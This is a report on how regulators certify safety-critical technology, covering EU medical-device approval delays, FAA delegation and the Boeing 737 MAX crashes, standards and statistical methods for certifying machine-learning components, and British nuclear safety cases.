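Large companies were much more likely to have cut their range (69%) than small and medium-sized ones (13%). A large company can drop its weakest sellers, but a firm with a single device must certify it or leave the market. The gap therefore does not necessarily mean the rules were easier on small firms.

In the Austrian National Public Health Institute's survey of companies, which the Commission also funded, 73 of 152 device makers had stopped supplying at least some devices to the EU since 2021. Of these, 46 said that a product's revenue did not justify the cost of getting it approved again, and 37 mentioned low sales. Some withdrawals were routine, as 16 companies were replacing old products and 14 had products at the end of their life. Only one company mentioned recalls or safety concerns.

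Certification is expensive for a device that sells in small numbers. The companies' median estimate for the total cost of a first product certificate was €100,000, and the median fee to the notified body was €50,000. A device that earns €20,000 a year would take five years to cover the total cost, about as long as the certificate lasts. Even so, only five of the 73 companies said that the devices they dropped included ones for rare conditions.

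These surveys probably overstate the problem. Trade associations helped distribute the institute's questionnaire, nobody knows how many companies received it, and those with complaints had more reason to reply. Companies drop products every year under any rules, and the surveys have no figures from before the Regulation for comparison. A count of companies that dropped products also does not show how many patients went without a device they needed.

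### What notified bodies and the Commission say in reply

Notified bodies say that manufacturers cause much of the delay. In February 2026, only 14 of the 52 bodies said that more than half of the files they received were complete. Team-NB reports that 65% of files lacked at least half of the necessary information. In the Austrian National Public Health Institute's survey of June 2025, notified bodies estimated that a file spends 44% of its time with them and 56% with the manufacturer for revision. At that split, eliminating the notified body's share entirely would shorten a 16-month certification by only about seven months.

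That split is the assessors' own estimate, and individual bodies put their share at 20% to 90%. Time with the manufacturer can also result from the assessor's questions. By the end of 2025, 48 of 52 bodies said that manufacturers asked to submit files late, while 80% of manufacturers said they met the agreed deadlines. Both could be true if the bodies had agreed to later dates.

The Commission's evaluation also found benefits. *Medical Device & In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Device Regulations*, a set of slides by Alkhayat, a Commission policy officer, lists improved safety, better evidence and more transparency alongside higher costs, longer certification and less predictability. The Commission was judging its own law, although the unfavourable findings suggest that it was not simply defending it. The evaluation was also early. It mainly covers the years to the end of 2024, and a year later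 22 of 52 notified bodies said that fewer than a quarter of their clients had finished moving their devices to the new rules.

### Postponed deadlines and a new proposal

Manufacturers could take their time because the EU kept extending the deadlines. During the pandemic it postponed the start of the Regulation by a year, to May 2021. Certificates from the old system were then due to expire by May 2024, but in 2023, because shortages were expected, the EU gave manufacturers that had begun the switch until the end of 2027 for high-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the rest. The extensions kept useful products on sale, but they also left many patients relying on devices certified under the old system, which had failed to catch PIP.

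Postponing the deadline also affected the assessors, because manufacturers had less reason to apply. Team-NB says its members received half as many applications for AI devices in 2025 as in the year before. It also says that notified bodies now have "too many resources" and that its members cut their in-house assessment staff by 8% and their contractors by 21% in 2025. It expects applications to keep falling until the EU votes on new rules, and warns that some bodies may close. That could leave too few trained assessors when the 2027 deadline approaches.

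The official figures are less dramatic than those from Team-NB, which surveyed only 41 notified bodies and has an interest in showing that delays are not its members' fault. The Austrian National Public Health Institute counted the equivalent of 4,897 full-time assessment staff across all 53 bodies at the end of 2025, almost exactly as many as in June. But the number with relevant clinical expertise fell from 992 to 854 in those six months, and a body without the right clinician cannot finish assessing a high-risk device, however many other assessors it has.

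In December 2025 the Commission proposed revising the Regulation. According to Alkhayat, the aims include lowering administrative costs and matching software classes more closely to actual risk, and device law would remain the main safety framework for medical AI, with the AI Act supporting it. Separately, the Commission drafted rules that would set time limits for notified bodies, which would pause at certain points. These time limits resemble the FDA's deadlines, but lack the fee-funded hiring that accompanied them.

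The revision was not yet law in early December 2026. The European Parliament's health committee had largely kept the Commission's text (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*), and the full Parliament was due to vote in December (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026). National ministers reached their own agreement on 8 December (Chronicle.lu, *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO*, 2026). The member states' position would take business from Germany's TÜV testing companies, and their association, TÜV-Verband, warns in *Medizinprodukte* that it would also mean fewer independent checks and leave gaps in safety.

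### Separating the causes

The best evidence that assessors were scarce comes from the early years. In October 2022, notified bodies gave a lack of resources as the reason for 61 of 232 refusals, or 26%. By February 2026, it accounted for 30 of the 524 reasons they gave, or 6%. The counts are rough, but the change is large. In addition, 48 of 52 bodies were accepting new clients at the end of 2025. The shortage seems to have eased as more bodies qualified and the deadlines moved.

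Certification still took more than a year at most bodies, so a shortage of assessors is unlikely to be the whole explanation. These times may partly reflect earlier conditions, since a certificate issued in early 2026 may be for an application that entered the queue in 2024. If capacity was the main problem, waiting times should fall during 2026 and 2027, at least until applications surge before the next deadline.

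Unclear rules probably contributed too. Of the 524 reasons for refusal, 85 were that the manufacturer had put its product in the wrong category or risk class, one of the first things it has to decide. The Commission found that the rules were complex and inconsistently applied. Files have improved even though the standard has not been relaxed. According to Team-NB, 78% were at most half complete in 2021, compared with 65% in 2025. The association has trained hundreds of manufacturers' staff since 2023. Guidance may have helped, but companies may instead have learned from experience, or those with the worst files may have given up.

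Strict rules are the most likely cause of the withdrawals. Companies mostly blamed the cost of approval relative to sales, and much of that cost would remain even if the rules were clear and there were no queue. Clearer rules would reduce the cost somewhat by avoiding some of the extra rounds of questions. The surveys do not show whether the abandoned devices were unsafe, or were safe but sold too little to cover the cost of proving it.

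The proposed revision would change both how strict the rules are and how clear they are, so the effects of the two changes will be just as hard to separate. The time limits for notified bodies could be more informative. If they take effect before the revision, and the clinical requirements stay the same until then, any fall in waiting times would show how much of the delay was within the assessors' control.

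## Aviation: software certification, delegated checking and the Boeing 737 MAX

In American aviation, many of the people who check a new aircraft work for the company that builds it, whereas Europe's notified bodies are separate companies from the manufacturers they assess. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, has relied on such people for decades with an excellent safety record. But in 2018 and 2019, two new Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed after a software function repeatedly forced their noses down. The FAA had left the final approval of that function to Boeing.

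### Certificates and hazards

A manufacturer needs a type certificate for its design, a production certificate for its factory and an airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft. The type certificate takes the most work. The company and the regulator agree which rules apply and how the company will use analysis, ground tests and flight tests to show compliance. A company that modifies an older design can apply for an amended type certificate, and the review then focuses on the changes. The 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967.

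Engineers list the aircraft's functions and work out what would happen if each one failed or operated when it should not. The worst plausible result determines how rare the failure must be and how much care any software involved requires under the DO-178C standard.

| Worst result of a failure | Target, per flight hour | Software level | Objectives to meet | Objectives needing an independent check |
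|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | 18 |
| Major: much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | 5 |
| Minor: slight inconvenience | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 | 2 |
| None | No target | E | 0 | 0 |

For physical parts, engineers can often reach these targets by duplication. Suppose a sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 flight hours. If one false reading can bring down the aircraft, the design misses the target for catastrophic failures by a factor of 10,000. If the system compares two independent sensors and switches itself off when they disagree, both would have to give false readings in the same hour, and the chance of that is one in ten billion. American rules also forbid designs in which a single failure can be catastrophic.

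### Three billion hours

Duplication does not work as well for software. Its faults are mistakes in design, so a second copy of the same program contains the same mistake and fails at the same moment. Testing cannot fill the gap either. If failures occur at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is

P(no failures) = e^(−*λT*)

To be 95% confident that the true rate is below some limit, engineers need a test long enough that a system at the limit would have only a 5% chance of passing without a failure. Setting e^(−*λT*) = 0.05 gives *λT* = 2.996, or roughly

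*λ* ≈ 3 / *T*

This is known as the rule of three. For a limit of one failure in a billion hours, *T* is about three billion hours, which would take a single aircraft 342,000 years of continuous flight. Boeing had delivered more than 2,300 MAX jets by the end of June 2026. If each flew 3,000 hours a year, the fleet would need more than 400 years to reach that total. One failure during that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Any significant change to the software could make the earlier hours irrelevant as evidence. The same arithmetic limits what test mileage can prove about driverless cars.

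### What DO-178C demands

Since nobody can measure such low rates in advance, regulators also judge how the company developed the software. Companies usually satisfy them by following DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011.

At Level A, developers break each system requirement into more detailed ones, and link each detailed requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. The links must work in both directions, so that a reviewer can find requirements that nobody has implemented and code that serves no requirement. For 30 of the 71 objectives, someone other than the author must do the verification.

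The tests must also exercise the code's structure. For example, a function might push the nose down only if the autopilot is off, the flaps are up and a sensor reports that the nose is too high. At Level C, tests have to run every statement at least once. At Level B, they must also make the decision come out both true and false. Level A requires evidence that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself, which takes at least four tests: one with all three conditions true, and three with a different condition false each time.

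These four tests would give the same results whether the function relied on one sensor or two. DO-178C is good at showing that code meets its requirements, but those requirements may be dangerous. The standard also gives no figure for how often Level A software fails. Confidence in it depends on experience and on whether the hazard analysis assigned each function the right level.

### Why the FAA lets manufacturers check themselves

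The FAA's Organization Designation Authorization programme allows companies to carry out certification work on the agency's behalf. Boeing has a unit of employees whose salaries it pays but who represent the FAA when they decide whether a design or an aircraft meets the rules.

The main argument for delegation is that the FAA could not easily do the work itself. Daniel Elwell, then its acting head, told a Senate hearing in March 2019 that taking back all the delegated work would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. He was defending the system, so the estimate may be high, but the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had only 47 employees, according to World of Aviation. A manufacturer's engineers also know its newest designs better than most officials can. A company can also add checkers as its workload grows, which helps to avoid a queue like the one at Europe's notified bodies.

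Delegated checking creates a conflict of interest, because the checkers' employer loses money when they delay an aircraft. The regulator may also lose the expertise to question the checkers as it hands over more work. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that by 2016 Boeing was doing 87% of the certification work on the MAX, including the plans that covered the function involved in both crashes.

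### How MCAS brought down two aircraft

The 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to correct for this. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one.

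The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes the two crashes that followed, which killed 346 people. In October 2018 a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air jet. On the next flight its false readings set off MCAS, which pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but left out how the crew had regained control. The following day a different crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 another faulty reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

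Boeing allowed MCAS to depend on one sensor because it expected pilots to correct any malfunction. Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing's analysis indicated that a delay of more than ten seconds could be catastrophic, and one of its test pilots took longer than that in a simulator. Boeing did not disclose the result, and most MAX pilots did not know that MCAS existed.

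Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, write that investigators have never blamed an airliner crash on a failure of software certified under DO-178. Their source dates from 2011, before the MAX was built. The claim may still be true, but only if one blames the MAX crashes on the requirements and the hazard analysis, since MCAS appears to have moved the stabiliser as its designers specified.

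### What the FAA knew

In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as part of an older function, to avoid extra certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA agreed, according to the House Transportation Committee. Boeing later gave MCAS much more power to lower the nose but never submitted certification documents on the change, as AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports. In 2016 one of the employees representing the FAA raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation. Boeing did not properly follow up on these concerns, and the employee did not pass them on to the FAA.

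The FAA had some chances to find the problem. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports that FAA test pilots knew MCAS had changed, but that briefings played down the change and key certification staff did not understand it. The agency had at first reserved the right to review MCAS itself, but Insurance Journal (2020) reports that the FAA handed final approval back to Boeing late in the process and that its certification engineers studied the function in detail only after the Lion Air crash.

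Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation (DOT OIG) confirmed much of the report. DOT OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS and that Boeing's system did not give its designated staff adequate independence.

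The same audit found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, so the process was inadequate. FAA guidance was unclear because it did not properly cover adding new technology to an old design. The rules were also too lax in not requiring Boeing to disclose its test pilot's slow reaction. The FAA lacked capacity too, because its engineers struggled to both certify aircraft and oversee Boeing's unit, and they lacked information that Boeing held.

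With more engineers, the FAA might have kept the review of MCAS in-house. More engineers would have helped less when the company withheld documents, or in the cases the House committee describes in which FAA managers overruled their own experts at Boeing's request. In an internal survey, 43% of the FAA employees who responded said the agency delegated too much.

### Trust after the crashes

Countries usually accept much of the FAA's work when they approve an American aircraft. After the second MAX crash, China, the European Union and Canada all grounded the aircraft before the FAA did so on 13 March 2019. They had stopped relying on the FAA's judgment that it was safe to fly. The FAA lifted its ban in November 2020. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) conducted its own review and lifted its ban in January 2021. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights on the MAX until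 January 2023. Poor trade relations may have contributed to China's delay.

Airlines kept buying the MAX. By the summer of 2026, Boeing reported more than 7,200 orders for the family, including aircraft already delivered. These orders are weak evidence of passengers' trust, because passengers rarely choose a flight by aircraft type. Airlines also have little choice, because only Airbus offers a rival on a similar scale, and switching means retraining crews and waiting years for delivery.

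### Reform and the return of delegation

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act let the FAA continue delegating certification work to manufacturers' employees, but gave the agency a say over which employees could act for it and set penalties for supervisors who interfered with those employees. It also required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA.

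Some of the old problems continued. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee's Republican chairman concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. An expert panel set up under the Act carried out more than 250 interviews. In a report that the FAA published, the panel said that some of the Boeing employees who represented the agency doubted they could report problems without retaliation.

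The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, then gave the power back in stages. From September 2025, Boeing and FAA inspectors issued certificates in alternate weeks, and since 20 July 2026 Boeing has again been able to issue them for all new MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA (2026) explained that its checks and Boeing's had produced comparable findings over eight months. In 2025, it had already renewed Boeing's wider authority for three years.

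The alternating weeks were a sensible trial, and more trials like it would be useful. But Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA would compare their results with its own, and the announcement gave no figures. The trial also covered only the final check on finished aircraft. The MCAS fault was in the design, so every MAX that passed inspection had it.

Direct checks by government inspectors had not been a complete safeguard either. In January 2024 a panel flew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in mid-air, when the FAA itself was issuing every airworthiness certificate for the MAX. Later that year, in *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), DOT OIG judged those processes ineffective. The FAA argues, as it did for the partial return (FAA, 2025), that handing the last check back to Boeing frees its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly, where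 they can catch faults earlier. That argument is reasonable, provided that the inspectors do move to the factory floor. The FAA also limited MAX production after the accident, and Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that the limit had risen from 38 aircraft a month to 47 by the summer of 2026.

The FAA now examines new designs more closely, and approval has been slow. It certified the smallest version, the MAX-7, in August 2026 after almost a decade. The FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, human factors and other safety-critical areas. It also required Boeing to redesign the engines' anti-ice system, which could overheat and weaken the surrounding structure. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the largest version, the MAX 10, followed in October and that its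 approval triggered new safety requirements for the rest of the MAX fleet.

The long wait has several causes, including new legal requirements, technical faults and more work for the FAA. Boeing says it now understands the requirements better and expects later aircraft to move through certification faster. If they do and the rules haven't changed, that would suggest unclear requirements caused some of the delay. The rule on changed products remains a source of confusion. The inspector general's page on the 2021 audit still lists 2 of its 14 recommendations as open, including one to update that rule to deal with new technology in old designs.

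### Software that learns from data

Aircraft makers want to use machine learning for tasks that are hard to program by hand. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) mentions perception in poor visibility and prediction of the best flight path. If a company trains a neural network to recognise runways in camera images, the training adjusts a very large number of weights until the network's answers are mostly right. No engineer can link a particular weight to a requirement.

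DO-178C's coverage tests also reveal little about such a neural network. They were designed for programs with many decision points, whereas much of a neural network performs the same multiplications and additions on every image. A few test images might run every line of code without showing whether the network can recognise a wet runway at dusk. *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a 2021 gap analysis from the engineering standards body SAE International, explained why the existing standards could not be used reliably for AI.

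SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been working since 2019 on a joint standard to fill the gap, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Under the seventh draft, described in SAE International and EUROCAE's slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), developers put a boundary around the learned model and the data processing it needs, and treat everything inside as one component. Requirements for the whole system determine how well the component must perform and how good its data must be. The remaining software still follows DO-178C.

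The first edition deliberately covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and it excludes information security and human factors. Developers cannot use it above Level C, which rules out learned components whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. This limit seems prudent, but it works only if the hazard analysis is right, and Boeing relied too heavily on pilots in its analysis of MCAS.

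Progress has been slow. The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting reports, including one on reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error), are due in mid-2027.

EASA is also writing rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07), partly to carry out the EU AI Act. For the runway camera, a company would have to define where and when the system is meant to work and show that its data represent those conditions. It would also have to test the model on unfamiliar and disturbed images, give pilots the information they need to judge its output and a workable way to override it, and monitor its performance in service. EASA (2026) stresses that putting a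 person in the loop is not enough, which the MAX crashes also suggest.

The proposal is the first of two steps. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that EASA planned the second for 2026, to apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation. EASA's list of its recent work, prepared for a conference in September 2026, did not include the second step.

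EASA's concept papers contain more detailed guidance. The March 2024 paper covered AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them and can act under their oversight (Level 2). In June 2026 EASA opened a ten-week consultation on a new version. According to EASA, this version adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, and explores Level 3, in which a system may operate with little or no human intervention. EASA also advises other authorities to ask what expertise, documents and test evidence they would need to oversee such systems, and what they could review themselves.

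### Statistical certificates for AI

Levy and Perl suggest that regulators should set a maximum failure rate for an AI system, as they do for aircraft, and then require developers to prove statistically that the system meets it. Their example is a car's emergency brake that uses a camera to detect pedestrians. The regulator first publicly sets *δ*, the highest acceptable probability of failure, and *ε*, the range of disturbances the system must cope with, such as glare or a scratched lens.

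The developer then runs a test called RoMA. It makes many slightly altered copies of an image that the model classifies correctly, and for each copy it records the model's confidence in the wrong answer it scores highest. If these confidence scores follow a bell curve, its tail gives an estimate of how often the model would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did during the test. A second tool, gRoMA, repeats this for many images, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the total is no higher than *δ*.

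This method is attractive to a regulator with few specialists because it needs no access to the model's internals and the developer can repeat it after each update. It also requires someone to state how much risk is acceptable. In an earlier study of small collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, RoMA took less than 16 minutes, and its estimates came within 1% of the exact answers, which took hours to compute.

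But aviation's targets are far more demanding than that. Levy and Perl elsewhere express such gaps in percentage points, and one percentage point is ten million times larger than one in a billion. Their margin for sampling error comes from a formula called Hoeffding's inequality. For a margin of *t* and a confidence level of 1 − *α*, the number of images needed is

*n* = ln(1/*α*) / (2*t*²)

Even if the model's estimated failure rate is zero, *t* can be no larger than *δ*. With the suggested *δ* of one in a billion and 99% confidence, *n* is about 2.3 billion billion images, which would take a computer 73,000 years to test at a million images a second. For a *δ* of one in a hundred, about 23,000 images would be enough, so the method may suit systems whose failures do little harm.

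The bell curve is another weak point, because the estimate depends on its far tail, where there is little or no data. Levy and Perl acknowledge that language models' scores often do not fit the curve when the input contains typing errors, and that the formal guarantee then fails. They also warn that sampling could miss a small group of inputs that cause disaster.

Their procedure also tests only images that the model already classifies correctly, so a camera system that misses 5% of pedestrians in clear conditions could still score well. A failure rate per image is different from a failure rate per hour. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, and converting one rate into the other requires assumptions about how many misclassified images in a row would prevent the car from braking.

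The certificate covers only the disturbances that the regulator chose in advance. Levy and Perl would add a monitor that makes the car carry out a safe manoeuvre when conditions fall outside the tested range. Engineers could write such a monitor as ordinary software and certify it in the traditional way, but first they would have to specify how it should recognise conditions that nobody had foreseen.

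## Nuclear power: the safety case and the price of high assurance

In Britain, a company that wants to run a nuclear reactor must write an argument that the reactor is safe, which a government regulator then checks for flaws. Driverless-car firms and AI companies have begun to borrow this method. But nuclear power's record is hard to reconcile with the view that assurance leads to adoption. Few technologies receive closer scrutiny, yet Britain has not completed a commercial reactor since 1995.

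### A licence and an argument

Nobody may install or operate a reactor in Britain without a site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The licence has 36 conditions, one of which requires an adequate safety case. ONR tells its inspectors that most of the conditions set goals and leave the specifics to the operator.

According to ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors, a safety case should lead from claims through arguments to evidence. A claim might be that the fuel will contain its radioactive products during normal operation and expected faults. The argument sets out why the claim follows from the evidence, which may include calculations, test results and operating records. The operator revises the case as the plant moves from design to construction, operation and dismantling, and normally reviews all of it at least every ten years. Inspectors check a sample of the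 case, concentrating on large hazards and new technology.

The law requires operators to reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", which means they must adopt a safety measure unless its cost, time or effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, adds two benchmarks for a person's yearly risk of death from a radiation accident, which guide inspectors but have no legal force. ONR considers a risk above 1 in 10,000 unacceptable, and it tells inspectors not to press for improvements when the risk is below 1 in a million.

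*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) reports that ONR has more than 600 staff and recovers about 95% of its costs from the companies it regulates. John Fingleton, an economist, led the government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce. An operator that dislikes ONR's decisions cannot take its fees to another regulator, just as a drug company cannot choose an alternative to the FDA.

### A small safety case for a shutdown system

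Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reactor has a fault once every ten years that requires it to shut down within seconds. The operator claims that the reactor will fail to shut down in time less than once in a million years.

The argument is that two different systems can each stop the reactor. A computer drops control rods into the core, and a hard-wired system injects a liquid that absorbs neutrons. If *f* is the number of faults a year, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the chances that each system fails when needed, and *c* is the chance that a single cause disables both, then approximately

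failures to shut down per year = *f* × (*p*₁*p*₂ + *c*)

| Part of the case | Evidence the operator might offer | What an inspector might ask |
|---|---|---|
| *f*: one fault in 10 years | Records from similar reactors | Were those reactors as old as this one will be? |
| *p*₁: the computer fails 1 time in 10,000 | Development records, independent analysis, simulated faults | Do the simulations resemble real faults? |
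| *p*₂: the liquid system fails 1 time in 1,000 | Tests of valves and pumps | Did the valves open at full pressure? |
| *c*: one cause disables both 5 times in a million | Separate rooms, sensors and power supplies | Do the two systems share anything at all? |

The result is about one failure in two million years, so the claim holds. Shared causes account for 98% of the remaining risk, so making either system ten times more reliable would barely change the total. But if both systems relied on one temperature sensor that gives them a false reading once in 10,000 faults, the reactor would fail to shut down about twenty times as often, and the claim would be false.

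Testing each system against its own specification could miss the shared sensor, much as software checks at Boeing could not show that MCAS needed a second sensor. The safety case also produces rules for running the plant. In this example, the operator could not keep the reactor at power while the liquid system was dismantled for maintenance, unless it had justified doing so.

### How much safety is enough

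The operator could also add a third shutdown system. Suppose the system would cost £20 million and reduce failures to one in ten million years, the plant would run for 60 years, and a failure would cause £50 billion of harm. The expected benefit is about £1.2 million. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than ten times the benefit, the limit is £12 million and the operator need not build the system. If it means more than twenty times, the limit is about £25 million and the operator must build it.

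No statute sets the right multiple. An operator that guesses too low risks a long dispute with its regulator, so it has a reason to spend more. Fingleton found numerous cases of costly measures that went far beyond what the law required. He blames, among other things, missing cost-benefit analysis, weak financial incentives and the wish to get a safety case accepted the first time. One company told his taskforce that it had decided against modular construction partly because it thought the regulator would not like it, though the regulator said nobody had asked. Modular construction could have saved a great deal of time and money.

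The problem in the modular case was a lack of clarity, or perhaps of confidence, since ONR had not demanded anything. Other complaints are that ONR is too strict. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), its reply to Fingleton, objects to a target in ONR's guidance that limits the public's dose from a nuclear site to 0.02 millisieverts a year. The average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources, 130 times as much.

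### Judging the software

Testing the finished code is not enough to show that safety software is sound, so the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also examines how the supplier specified, designed and wrote it. Under ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), an operator should generally assume that a computer-based system will fail about three in every ten times it is needed, unless the operator can justify a better figure.

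To make the safety case for software, the operator needs two kinds of evidence. "Production excellence" means showing that the supplier followed good practice from the first specification to the final tests. "Independent confidence building" means that a separate team examines the finished product, preferably with methods the supplier did not use. If that team finds many faults, the operator has to correct them and also re-examine how the supplier made the software, because the same mistakes may be elsewhere in it.

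Even with both kinds of evidence, the best claim ONR currently considers justifiable for one computer-based system is one failure in 10,000 demands. Tests can support a claim of that size. By the reasoning behind aviation's rule of three, but with 99% confidence, the number of failure-free tests needed to support a failure chance of *p* per demand is

*n* ≈ 4.6 / *p*

or about 46,000 tests. At ten minutes each, one test rig would need 320 days. That is a long time but a feasible one, unlike the three billion hours that aviation's targets would take. ONR gets the rest of the reliability from a second system. Where a vital safety function needs diverse systems and one uses a computer, another should work without one.

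This policy changed the EPR, the French reactor design now under construction at Hinkley Point C in Somerset. In 2009 British regulators objected that its computer-based safety systems were not independent enough of each other, and the designers added a hard-wired backup. In 2011 the safety report also gained a section on production excellence, independent checks and statistical testing, according to the revision history in EDF Energy (2012).

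### The Nimrod and its paperwork

A safety case has an obvious weakness, because its author usually wants to conclude that the system is safe. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful one would have identified the danger.

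ONR reproduces his list of faults for its inspectors. Outside consultants produced huge documents about aircraft they might never have seen, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. They set out to show that an aircraft was safe when they should have asked how it might be unsafe. Operators at the Nimrod's base did not know the original safety case existed, and only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, gave full access to it. The review also endorsed a list of traps by Tim Kelly of the University of York, including the "apologetic" case, which explains away a known defect to avoid a redesign, and the elaborate diagram that makes a weak argument look strong.

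Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but making them shorter, writing them in-house and calling them "risk cases". ONR now expects a case to include an account of its weaknesses and to involve the people who run the plant. These remedies are sensible, but they depend on somebody having the skill and time to challenge the argument, and Kelly thought such people were often missing.

Nuclear safety cases are still long. Sixteen years after the Nimrod review, Fingleton found that confused responsibilities and excessive technical review had inflated them, and recommended giving them back to operators as working documents. An earlier ONR inspection guide, which drew on the Nimrod review, may have made this worse by urging operators to get safety cases "right first time", because authors who fear rejection more than length will add pages. Fingleton names that same ambition as a cause of excess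 caution.

### The American rulebook

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is more inclined than the British regulator to tell companies what to build. Its 1984 rule on reactors that fail to shut down lists the equipment each type must have. Boiling-water reactors, for example, must have a standby system with the same effect as injecting 86 gallons a minute of boron solution at a specified concentration. A British operator could propose any system it could justify.

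A detailed rule lets a company know in advance what will pass, and a less experienced inspector can check compliance. It works badly for designs that nobody foresaw when the rule was written. The NRC wrote much of its rulebook for water-cooled reactors, so a company that cools its reactor with liquid sodium has to seek exemptions or show that its own approach is as good. A goal is easier to apply to new designs, but both the company and the regulator need people who can judge a safety argument. The two approaches differ less in practice than on paper. The NRC also uses risk calculations, and Fingleton says that British guidance, meant to support judgement, has become prescriptive.

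### Approved and never built

Some evidence suggests that regulation makes British reactors expensive. Stuart Crooks, the managing director of Hinkley Point C, told staff in January 2024 that British rules had required 7,000 changes to the EPR, with 35% more steel and 25% more concrete. He was explaining a delay, and the count does not show which changes made the plant safer. Fingleton calls Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and says regulation is central to the problem. But he kept the supporting submissions confidential so that people would speak freely, which makes his case studies hard for outsiders to check.

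Since 2007 British regulators have offered a voluntary review of reactor designs before anyone applies to build on a particular site. The EPR's review took about five years. The large designs that passed had very different outcomes, which suggests that slow approval was not the main obstacle to building them.

| Design | Approved | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| EPR (France) | December 2012 | EDF decided to invest in 2016; under construction |
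| AP1000 (United States) | March 2017 | Toshiba abandoned its British project in 2018 |
| ABWR (Japan) | December 2017 | Hitachi suspended its project in 2019 over finance |
| HPR1000 (China) | February 2022 | Stalled amid concern about Chinese involvement |

A faster review might have helped the developers by getting them to a decision before their finances or the politics changed, but they would still have had to find the money. American projects had similar problems. NuScale won approval for a small reactor, but its first project collapsed in 2023 after the expected price of its power rose by more than half. Two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia received their licences in 2012 but started about seven years late and cost more than double the original estimate. Their designer, Westinghouse, went bankrupt during construction.

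Finance matters so much because a reactor earns nothing until it is finished. If a plant costs £10 billion to build, with the spending spread evenly over the construction years and paid for with borrowed money, the debt when it opens is as follows.

| Interest rate | Built in 6 years | Built in 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | £11.1 billion | £12.5 billion |
| 8% | £12.2 billion | £15.8 billion |

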